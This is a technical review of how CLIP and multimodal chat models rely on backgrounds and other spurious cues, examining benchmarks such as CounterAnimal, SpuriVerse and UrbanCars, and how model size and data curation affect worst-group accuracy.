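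This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The selecting model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass. For vultures, its accuracy fell from 87.8% in the sky to 41.8% in trees. The *easy-hard drop* is the difference in accuracy between easy and hard photographs, averaged over the 45 animals so that each counts equally.

Because the photographs are real, the two groups can differ in more than background. For example, a vulture in the sky is flying, while one in a tree is perched. When *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* removed the backgrounds, the drop for a CLIP ViT-L/14 shrank only from 15.0 points to 8.5, so it is an imperfect measure of reliance on backgrounds.

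### Larger CLIP models drop less, but they all drop

Wang and colleagues tested 28 CLIP models and found drops of 6.6 to 30.2 points. The table shows some of them, along with some models trained on ImageNet's labels. LAION-2B is a larger collection of about two billion pairs. DataComp and DFN are heavily filtered web datasets. ViT-G and ViT-bigG are larger than ViT-H.

| Model | Pretraining data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
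|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7 | 73.1 | 12.6 |
| CLIP ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 86.8 | 73.3 | 13.5 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI (400 million pairs) | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
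| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI (400 million pairs) | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN | 90.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

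These results support both sides of the debate. Every CLIP model did worse on the unusual backgrounds, including the largest ones and those with the best data. But among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop for ViT-bigG was roughly half that for ViT-B/16. ViT-G departs slightly from this trend, though it too did much better than ViT-B/16.

The averages have some exceptions. Among models trained on LAION-400M, the drop in accuracy for garter snakes grew from 48 points for ViT-B/32 to 67 for ViT-L/14. The larger model recognized more snakes on grass (86% versus 68%) but no more on bare earth, where both models were right less than 20% of the time.

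Adding more data of the same kind helped little. LAION-2B has about five times as many pairs as LAION-400M, but using it reduced the drop by only 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. OpenAI's 400 million pairs gave smaller drops than LAION-2B for both models. The filtered datasets did better still. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp or DFN had a slightly smaller drop than ViT-bigG trained on LAION-2B, although ViT-bigG is several times larger. Higher image resolution also helped. For ViT-H/14 trained on a larger DFN dataset, the drop was 9.4 points with images 224 pixels wide and 6.6 points with images 384 pixels wide.

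More surprisingly, ImageNet models lost less accuracy than most CLIP models. The most closely matched pair is the ImageNet ViT-B/16 and the CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DFN, which have the same image architecture and are both 85.0% accurate on easy photographs. On hard photographs, the ImageNet model is 75.0% accurate and the CLIP model is 70.6% accurate. Wang and colleagues conclude that web data has its own spurious correlations, and they prove that a simplified linear model trained with CLIP's objective can learn them.

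### Does the selection of photographs explain the result?

The objection that Wang and colleagues raise against the ImageNet variants can also be raised against CounterAnimal. They chose each pair of backgrounds because one CLIP model did well on one and badly on the other. Some of that difference will be specific to that model, so very different models, such as ImageNet models, should have smaller drops in accuracy even if they rely on backgrounds just as much. ImageNet models have also trained on roughly 1,300 labelled photographs of each of these animals, while a zero-shot CLIP model is given only the name.

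The selecting model has an unusually large drop of 30.2 points, compared with 22 to 24 points for ViT-B/32 models trained on other datasets with the same image size. Wang and colleagues therefore exclude both ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M from their scaling analysis.

Their main reply is a second dataset, CounterAnimal-I, which they made in the same way but with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the selecting model.

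| Model | Drop on CounterAnimal (CLIP selected) | Drop on CounterAnimal-I (ResNet-50 selected) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M (selected CounterAnimal) | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (selected CounterAnimal-I) | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| CLIP ViT-G/14, LAION-2B | 13.5 | 16.3 |
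| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The ranking mostly reverses, and CLIP models now drop less than comparable ImageNet models. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of model learned different spurious features from different data. That may be true, but selection alone would also produce a reversal. Each selecting model drops 10 to 12 points more on the photographs it selected than on the other set, which suggests how strong the selection effect can be.

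So the reply doesn't show that ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds than CLIP models do. For the two ViT-B/16 models with matched accuracy, the average drop over both datasets is 14.5 points for CLIP and 14.2 for ImageNet. The reply also doesn't address the difference in training, since the ImageNet models were trained on labelled examples of every animal in both datasets.

CounterAnimal-I is much better evidence about CLIP on its own, because an ImageNet model selected its photographs. CLIP models still dropped between 9 and 21 points on it. Larger models still tend to drop less, but the trend is less regular. On LAION-2B, going from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG reduces the drop by 4.2 points, compared with 9.4 on CounterAnimal, and ViT-G does hardly better than ViT-B/16. Some of the steep decline on CounterAnimal may therefore come from larger models being less like the small one that selected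 its photographs. With OpenAI's data, however, moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 reduces the drop more on CounterAnimal-I (3.0 points) than on CounterAnimal (1.4 points).

Results for individual animals also suggest that the effect extends beyond one model. Wang and colleagues report these results for four other CLIP models, giving 180 comparisons between an easy and a hard background. Accuracy was lower on the hard background in 176. The exceptions include beavers, which the LAION-400M ViT-B/16 recognized more often on grass (85.0%) than in water (75.7%). Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, for beavers and hyenas, their procedure probably overfitted to the model used to choose the backgrounds.

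Another check is to count the backgrounds in web images, which doesn't depend on any model's accuracy on the test photographs. Wang and colleagues used a search tool to find the 100 images in LAION-5B, a still larger web collection, that best matched each animal's name. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. For example, 50 images showed an agama lizard on rock and 8 showed one in a tree. Some of the counts are tiny, and for the arctic fox and the ptarmigan the hard background was slightly more common. Still, the overall pattern is what one would expect if CLIP learned these associations from web images. It is weak evidence about how CLIP compares with ImageNet models, because backgrounds that are common on the web are probably common in ImageNet as well.

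The size of the drop depends partly on the wording of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of 80 prompts instead of using only "A photo of ...", the drop for the CLIP model that had selected the photographs fell from 30.2 points to 23.5. They conclude that their procedure overfitted mainly to the prompt and not to the model. The model must still have played some part, since its drop remained the largest of any they tested. Other CLIP models improved too. The DFN ViT-B/16 dropped 10.9 points, less than one point more than the ImageNet ViT-B/16, even though a CLIP model had selected the photographs.

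Many of the remaining errors are confusions between a few similar labels. If an answer counts as correct when the right animal is among the model's top five guesses, the accuracy drop for ViT-bigG trained on LAION-2B shrinks from 10.6 points to 2.3. For ViT-B/16, it shrinks from 20.0 to 6.4. An unusual background often seems to change which of several plausible animals the model ranks first, and less often makes it miss the right animal altogether.

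### Early chat models on CounterAnimal

Many multimodal chat models pass the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model. These chat models could inherit the encoder's reliance on backgrounds, or the language model could correct for it. Wang and colleagues tested two such models from 2023, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. They asked "What is the main object in the image?" and compared how likely each model was to answer with each of 20 easily confused labels.

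MiniGPT-4 scored 48.0% on easy photographs and 39.7% on hard ones, and LLaVA scored 40.1% and 30.1%. With the same 20 labels, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 86.4% and 72.1%. (The paper's main comparison instead lists CLIP's scores with 1,000 labels.) The chat models dropped by fewer points, 8.3 and 10.0 compared with CLIP's 14.3, but they started from lower accuracy. Relative to their scores on easy photographs, MiniGPT-4 and CLIP each lost 17% and LLaVA lost 25%. There is no sign here that adding a language model made the system less dependent on context.

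### SpuriVerse

A test that only asks for the names of animals covers a small part of what chat models do. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious features in general questions about images. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks wrong. When asked which of these errors might have come from a spurious correlation, it picked out 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those.

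Yang and colleagues then tested each suspected feature. For example, a model might say it is raining because someone in a sunny photograph is holding an umbrella. To test this, they had GPT-4o describe two sunny scenes, one with an umbrella and one without, and used an image generator to make ten pictures of each. They kept the question if at least one of three chat models was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the misleading feature. This left 124 questions about real images, each with ten additional synthetic images containing the misleading feature.

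Only some of the 124 errors involve backgrounds. In the largest category, at 37%, a prominent object draws the answer away from the object the question is about. Another 33% involve objects that usually occur together, as when a model says a person walking with ski poles is skiing. A few, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, look more like ordinary visual confusion than reliance on a spurious feature.

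Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The last column below gives accuracy on random questions from the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Real images (%) | Synthetic images (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.9 | 42.8 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
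| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

Every model did worse than random guessing on the real images, but these were chosen because GPT-4o got them wrong, which makes the result less damning. GPT-4o's own score of 15.3% is almost uninformative, and other models will share some of its mistakes. The synthetic images are a better test, since Yang and colleagues made them afterwards. The best models got about half of these right, compared with more than 80% of ordinary questions, but ordinary questions may be easier for unrelated reasons. The fairest comparison would be with the matching pictures that lack the misleading feature, but Yang and colleagues used those to choose the questions, so that difference would be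 inflated too.

Model size made no consistent difference. The 90-billion-parameter Llama did better than the 11-billion one on ordinary questions but worse on both kinds of misleading image. The two Qwen2.5 models were about equal on synthetic images, but GPT-4o scored 47.0% on them, twice the 23.4% of its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. With only 124 real images, a difference of a few points between models could easily be due to chance.

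Warning models about spurious features improved accuracy more than increasing their size did. When prompted to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them, Llama-3.2-11B rose from 35.5% to 50.0% on the real images and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 37.9% to 51.6%. GPT-4o rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, but the questions were chosen because it had failed them, so almost any change of prompt would raise its score. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by about two points or less. The models could evidently extract more from these images than their usual answers reflected.

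### What fine-tuning changed

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on some of the misleading features and tested them on others. The scores below are averages over five splits of the data, each with about 25 real test images.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-11B, real images (%) | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary questions (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, real images (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary questions (%) |
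|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Real misleading images | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Synthetic misleading images | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Synthetic misleading images and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on synthetic images roughly doubled the models' accuracy on misleading features they had not trained on, but lowered their accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to ignore shortcuts in general, and do worse on ordinary questions because they normally depend on those shortcuts. The models may instead have learned to reject the obvious answer, which works well when every training question has a misleading obvious answer but works poorly on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

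The order of the answers may also have contributed. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, found that option B is correct for more than 60% of SpuriVerse questions. A model could therefore score over 60% by learning to always answer B. This can't fully explain a score near 80%, but it could explain much of the improvement.

The low scores of models without fine-tuning are more reliable. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the answer options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.5%, Llama-3.2-11B 39.8% and Gemma3-12B 33.6%. Reasoning step by step raised Qwen to 47.4% and Gemma to 38.9%, but didn't help Llama.

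Ye and colleagues then tried separating seeing from reasoning. In their system, a text-only language model receives the question but not the image. It sends a vision model simple questions, such as whether there is a bicycle or what is to the left of the sofa, and works out the answer from the replies. The vision model never receives the original question, so it has less opportunity to guess the whole answer from the setting. After reinforcement learning on 641 questions from other datasets, this system reached 53.8% with Qwen as the vision model and 46.5% with Llama. Some of the reliance on context therefore seems to arise when a model combines what it has detected into an answer. Better reasoning can't fix every error, though, since human reviewers traced 56 of 100 errors sampled from three benchmarks to the vision model.

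### Tests from 2026

More recent tests often use an unusual object instead of an unusual setting. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) paired ordinary images with altered versions that break a familiar rule, such as a bird with the wrong number of wings. Here the object's identity is the spurious feature. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the ordinary images and 46.7% on the altered ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The prompts deliberately drew attention to the usual rule before asking the question, so these scores probably overstate how often the problem occurs in normal use.

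*CounterCount* (2026) reports a similar fall when models count the parts of an object. Average accuracy across 16 models was 91.6% on normal images and 49.5% on altered ones, while people remained close to perfect. Most wrong answers gave the usual number of parts. Steering the models' attention towards the parts they had to count improved their accuracy, which suggests that the models had encoded the relevant details but gave them too little weight.

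*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports that chat models have systematic difficulty identifying objects that don't normally appear in the kind of scene shown. The models it tested include GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. These four date from 2025 and the paper appeared in November 2026, so their scores can't be assumed to hold for the strongest chat models of late 2026.

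*Causal-HalBench* (2025), which changes the context of objects in images, concludes that recent models such as Qwen2.5-VL can be markedly more susceptible to spurious correlations than older ones. It suggests that larger training sets are the reason. The evidence is mixed, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the best result of any model on one of the benchmark's main measures of susceptibility but lower accuracy on another.

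## The case that training data matter more than model size

Wang and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on filtered data had smaller accuracy drops on CounterAnimal, while five times as much LAION data made little difference. This fits earlier work by Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), who tested several possible reasons for CLIP's good results on variants of ImageNet in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They ruled out the number of training images, the use of language and CLIP's training objective. Switching the training images from ImageNet to YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, changed robustness substantially, and they concluded that the training distribution matters most. Their result is about the kind of data, so it doesn't imply that more data of the same kind would help.

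In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues compared the effects of data and model size across 194 models from OpenCLIP, an open collection of image-text models. The models span 16 families and 24 training datasets. They tested each model zero-shot on three tasks, measuring ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy (WGA) on CelebA and on UrbanCars, which has two spurious features.

### UrbanCars

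Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars because most benchmarks contain only one spurious feature, while real photographs contain several. Each image shows a car in the center, a background behind it and a smaller object to its right. The task is to classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan or hatchback, or "country", such as a truck or van. The background is either urban, such as an alley or crosswalk, or rural, such as a forest or field road. The object is either urban, such as a fire hydrant or stop sign, or a farm animal. The two types of car, background and object combine to make eight groups.

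The background matches the car in 95% of training images, and the object independently matches it in 95%. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is 20 of the 8,000 images. The test set has equal numbers of images for all eight combinations of car, background and object.

A model trained on these images can do very badly when both cues mislead it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy when the test groups were weighted as in training, but 20.0% on the worst group. When only one cue was misleading, the other still supported the right answer, and accuracy fell by 8.3 points for the background and 10.1 for the object. When both were misleading, it fell by 61.4 points.

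Li and colleagues considered WGA a poor summary of such results because it reflects only the images on which both cues are misleading, so they proposed reporting the three drops separately. Sarridis and colleagues used WGA as their main measure but also compared images with different numbers of misleading cues.

As with Waterbirds, zero-shot models do not use the training set. If a cow in the image makes such a model more likely to answer "truck", the model learned that association in pretraining.

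### What the 194 models show

Sarridis and colleagues first calculated rank correlations. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Rank correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

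Larger models are clearly better on ImageNet, but model size has no detectable relationship with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The amount of training data is a useful predictor on all three tests. ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of performance on UrbanCars, with a correlation of 0.27.

The smallest datasets, which produce models that perform poorly in general, probably account for much of the correlation for data size. Models trained on CommonPool-13M, which has 13 million image-text pairs from the web, average 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% worst-group accuracy (WGA) on UrbanCars. Average WGA rises to 40.7% with 128 million pairs and 62.0% with about a billion, but is 60.8% with 12.8 billion. The models trained on larger pools are also larger, so even the early gains may not come from data alone.

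To isolate the effect of model size, Sarridis and colleagues compared each model with every larger one in the same matched set. The eleven sets gave 26 comparisons.

| Test | Average change in the larger model (points) | Larger model better | Larger model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.6 | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA WGA | −0.6 | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars WGA | −4.2 | 12 | 13 |

The remaining UrbanCars comparison was a tie. Across all 194 models, larger ones tend to do better on CelebA, but that advantage disappears among models trained on the same data. It may have come largely from large models being trained on better data.

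Finally, they calculated correlations for images with different misleading cues.

| UrbanCars images | Correlation of accuracy with model size | Correlation of accuracy with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background misleads | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Object misleads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both mislead | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models exploit context better, which helps when the context agrees with the label and becomes unreliable when it doesn't. That would explain the pattern, but the correlation with size is still positive when both cues mislead, and it should be negative if larger models simply relied more on context. A misleading background barely changes the correlation (0.49, compared with 0.52). The decline comes mainly from the second object, so these results do little to weaken the earlier evidence that larger models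 cope better with unusual backgrounds.

### Large swings between similar models

The changes on UrbanCars range from −48 to +35 points, with an average loss of 4.2 points. The table shows six of the eleven matched sets. CLIPA models have the same design as CLIP but use a training method that takes less compute. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are Google's versions of CLIP, which Google trained on its web dataset, WebLI.

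| Models | Image width (pixels) | UrbanCars WGA, smallest to largest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | 72.8, 48.8, 70.0, 78.4 |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | 52.8, 79.2, 58.4 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 256 | 82.4, 34.4, 50.4 |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 384 | 78.4, 38.4, 73.6 |
| SigLIP, WebLI | 384 | 67.2, 56.8 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP 2 | 378 | 76.8, 31.2 |

Chance alone can't explain swings as large as the 48-point fall from SigLIP 2's base model (B) to its large one (L). According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the UrbanCars test set has 1,000 images, or 125 per group. For a group accuracy of around 60%, that gives a standard error of about four points, so sampling could account for a difference of a few points between two models.

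The average drop in score also comes mainly from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. In the nine comparisons within these families, the larger model scored an average of 14.9 points lower. In the other 17 comparisons, it scored an average of 1.5 points higher. The largest model did worse than the smallest in all five SigLIP and SigLIP 2 sets. In the other six sets, the largest did better in four, tied in one and did much worse in one.

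Even within SigLIP, accuracy doesn't fall steadily with size. SO400M, a third SigLIP model with 384-pixel images, has a larger image encoder than the L model and reached 86.4%, compared with 56.8% for L and 67.2% for B. It isn't in the matched set because its patches are slightly smaller, which could give it some advantage. But Sarridis and colleagues found that even doubling the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered accuracy by only 6.8 points on average.

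Resolution can have a similarly erratic effect. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored 50.4% on UrbanCars with 256-pixel images and 73.6% with 384-pixel ones, although its ImageNet accuracy was almost the same (84.5% and 85.0%). Its general ability to recognize objects therefore changed little, and the gap on UrbanCars may instead reflect a preference for one of the two classes.

### When a model favors one class

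A zero-shot model labels a car "urban" if the image is more similar to the urban text than to the country text:

$$d(x) = s_{\text{urban}}(x) - s_{\text{country}}(x) > 0.$$

If the wording adds the same amount to $d(x)$ for every image, the model will give one answer too often, whatever the background. Ordinary training on UrbanCars would correct this because each class makes up half of the training images, but a zero-shot model doesn't get this training.

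The following accuracies are invented to show how this affects WGA. Model A ignores the background and the second object but favors the class "country". Model B favors neither class but relies on both cues.

| Accuracy (%) | Both cues agree | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, country cars | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Model A, urban cars | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
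| Model B, country cars | 90 | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Model B, urban cars | 90 | 80 | 80 | 65 |

WGA is 45% for model A, which ignores context, and 65% for model B, which relies on it, so WGA ranks the two models in the wrong order. The drop in accuracy within each class ranks them correctly, at zero for A and 25 points for B. Sarridis and colleagues don't report results separately for urban and country cars, so readers can't tell from their tables how much of a low score comes from context and how much from class preference.

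*Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) found that zero-shot CLIP predicts some ImageNet classes far more often than others, despite its good overall accuracy. When CLIP confuses two classes, the errors tend to go in one direction. On another dataset, for example, it often misclassified ships as planes.

The prompts for UrbanCars could easily create a preference. For country cars, Sarridis and colleagues used the words "truck", "jeep" and "pickup". But about half of the country car models in Li and colleagues' full list are SUVs, and many others are vans or minivans. A vision model that distinguishes trucks precisely may match an SUV to "compact" or "sedan" instead. Two vision models could recognize SUVs equally well and still classify them differently, because neither set of words describes an SUV. This might explain some of the large swings, but no one appears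 to have tested it.

Sarridis and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the prompts by repeating the UrbanCars and CelebA tests with the 80 sentence templates normally used for ImageNet, such as "a bad photo of the ...". On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and WGA rose from 0.05 to 0.19, while the correlation for data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The ranking of the two factors is therefore fairly stable, but the claim that model size is irrelevant holds up less well, because a correlation of 0.19 across 194 models is statistically significant, though weak. Changing the templates would also not fix a problem with the word "truck" itself.

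### How people curate web data

Sarridis and colleagues argue that data quality matters as well as quantity. They contrast curated datasets with unfiltered ones, but almost every large image-text dataset involves some selection. LAION's creators, for example, ran an existing CLIP model on image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept a pair if its caption was in English and its image and text embeddings were similar enough.

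Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, set up a competition for better ways of selecting data. They collected 12.8 billion pairs, called CommonPool, and fixed the model and the amount of training so that only the choice of data varied. Their own best dataset, DataComp-1B, contains the 1.4 billion pairs that pass two tests:

1. The similarity between image and caption, according to OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, is in the top 30%.
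2. The image resembles ImageNet. Gadre and colleagues sorted the images into 100,000 clusters and kept only clusters that were the nearest match for at least one ImageNet training image.

A data filtering network (DFN) replaces these steps with a single model trained to filter data. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained a small CLIP model on 357 million image-text pairs with captions that people had verified, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet and two collections of captioned photographs. They used it to score every pair in CommonPool and kept the top 15%, about two billion pairs, as DFN-2B. Filtering a larger pool produced DFN-5B. They found that a model's own ImageNet accuracy doesn't predict how well it filters, and that mixing even a small amount of unfiltered data into a filter's training set made it much worse at filtering.

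In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) built MetaCLIP by matching captions against a long list of concepts, then sampling from the matches so that common concepts would not dominate. They report that a base-size model trained on 400 million of these image-caption pairs reached 70.8% on ImageNet, compared with 68.3% for one trained on OpenAI's data.

### The 25-point gain from curation

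In their most striking claim about curation, Sarridis and colleagues attribute a gap of about 25 points in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars to curation alone. Models trained on DFNDR-2B average 78.7%, while those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, a dataset of similar size, average 54.1%. But DFNDR-2B differs from CommonCrawl-2.5B in much more than filtering.

The "DR" stands for dataset reinforcement, which stores the outputs of other models alongside the training data. As Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileCLIP2*, explain, they started from DFN-2B and had a captioning model write five new captions for each image. They also stored embeddings of the images and captions from two large CLIP models, the "teachers". For each batch, the new model learns to reproduce the teachers' similarities between every image and every caption. Its loss is

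$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{distill}},$$

where $L_{\text{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's usual loss and $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures the disagreement with the teachers. Learning from another model's outputs in this way is called distillation.

Faghri and colleagues measured these effects on ImageNet with samples of 12 million pairs. Replacing DataComp data with DFN data raised accuracy from 44.6% to 49.9%. Adding new captions and distillation to the DFN data raised it to 63.0%, a much larger gain. With both additions, the DFN data were only 1.4 points better than the DataComp data. They did not test UrbanCars, but the 194-model study includes models trained on some of the relevant datasets:

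| Models trained on | Filtering | Reinforcement | Average UrbanCars WGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | Basic CLIP filter | No | 62.2 |
| DataComp-1B | DataComp | No | 62.0 |
| DataCompDR-1B (MobileCLIP) | DataComp | Yes | 60.6 |
| DFN-2B | DFN | No | 62.8 |
| DFNDR-2B | DFN | Yes | 78.7 |

Models trained on DFN-filtered data without reinforcement score about the same as those trained on LAION-2B, and reinforcement with DataComp data doesn't help either. The high score appears only when Faghri and colleagues combine DFN filtering with reinforcement and use teachers trained on DFN data. Most of the DFNDR-2B models also belong to a single family, MobileCLIP2, so its architecture may contribute to the score. Because the smaller models learn from larger teachers, the result is a poor example of data mattering independently of model size.

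The low-scoring dataset, CommonCrawl-2.5B, was probably curated too. Sarridis and colleagues describe it as unfiltered, but Hugging Face's page for *metaclip-h14-fullcc2.5b*, a model with the same data size and source, describes that model as MetaCLIP applied to 2.5 billion pairs from Common Crawl. If both names refer to the same data, the 25-point gap is between two curated datasets.

A similar problem affects CommonPool, which Sarridis and colleagues also describe as unfiltered. Gadre and colleagues report ImageNet accuracy for six models, one trained on the whole pool of 1.28 billion image-text pairs and five trained on simple filtered subsets. The six accuracies have a mean of 54.0% and a standard deviation of 4.5 points, exactly the figures that Sarridis and colleagues give for CommonPool-1B. Most of the CommonPool-1B models they call unfiltered therefore seem to have been trained on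 filtered data.

DFN-5B has the second-highest average on UrbanCars, at 77.0%, compared with 62.8% for DFN-2B, which uses the same filter. The effects of data size and model size can't be separated here, because Fang, Jose and colleagues used DFN-5B only for ViT-H, a larger model than the ones they trained on DFN-2B.

Averages for whole datasets can mislead in the other direction as well. MetaCLIP-400M averages 47.5% on UrbanCars and the less carefully selected LAION-400M averages 60.3%, which suggests that MetaCLIP's curation does harm. Comparing models with the same image architecture gives a different picture:

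| Pretraining data | ViT-B/32, UrbanCars WGA (%) | ViT-B/16, UrbanCars WGA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (400 million pairs) | 29.6 | 51.2 |
| LAION-400M | 52.0 | 66.4 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 54.4 | 71.2 |
| LAION-2B | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 69.2 | 70.8 |

The training data clearly affect the score, since models with the same architecture, each trained on 400 million pairs, differ by 20 points or more. MetaCLIP-400M is slightly ahead of LAION-400M for both models, but the margin is barely larger than chance could produce. Adding data from the same source helped ViT-B/32 by about 14 points but barely changed ViT-B/16. Class preference could affect these comparisons too, as different captions may give words like "compact" and "jeep" different associations.

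### Does filtering weaken the link between object and context?

These filters select pairs in which the caption matches the image. They don't specifically select ducks on lawns. *Data Filtering Networks* defines its filters as evaluating each pair separately, so they can't detect that most of the ducks they have kept are on water. *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024) states that DFN-2B involves no further curation based on image content, apart from privacy and safety filters.

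Such a filter could even strengthen the link. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 photographs captioned "duck", 800 on water and 200 on land. If the filter relies on water to recognize ducks, it will give the photographs on water higher scores. If it keeps 20% of those and 10% of the ones on land, the filtered dataset will have 160 ducks on water and 20 on land, and the share on water will have risen from 80% to 89%.

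Filtering could also have the opposite effect. Some web captions name an animal that isn't visible, and a photograph of an empty pond captioned "duck" teaches a model to associate water with ducks. A good filter removes that pair. It may also keep a photograph captioned "duck on a lawn" because the whole caption matches, which gives the model an example of a duck away from water. Which effect is stronger depends on the filter and the captions, and the studies of these filters didn't compare the two.

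Balancing by topic doesn't solve the problem either. MetaCLIP can limit how many captions mention ducks, but if most of the matching photographs show water, a random sample of them will too. *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) criticizes MetaCLIP for overlooking the distribution of visual concepts and proposes balancing clusters of similar images as well as captions. That might help if ducks on land form their own cluster, since sampling evenly across clusters would then make those photographs more common.

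The DataComp experiments give some controlled evidence on the general effect of filtering. Gadre and colleagues trained the same ViT-L/14 for the same number of steps on the full pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs and on a filtered subset, DataComp-1B. With filtering, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 79.2% on ImageNet and from 61.2% to 67.9% on average across six ImageNet variants, so the gap between the two stayed at about 11 points. Filtering made the model better at recognizing objects, but by this measure it didn't make the model less sensitive to a change in the type of image. The variants test many changes besides context, so the average could hide a reduced dependence on backgrounds.

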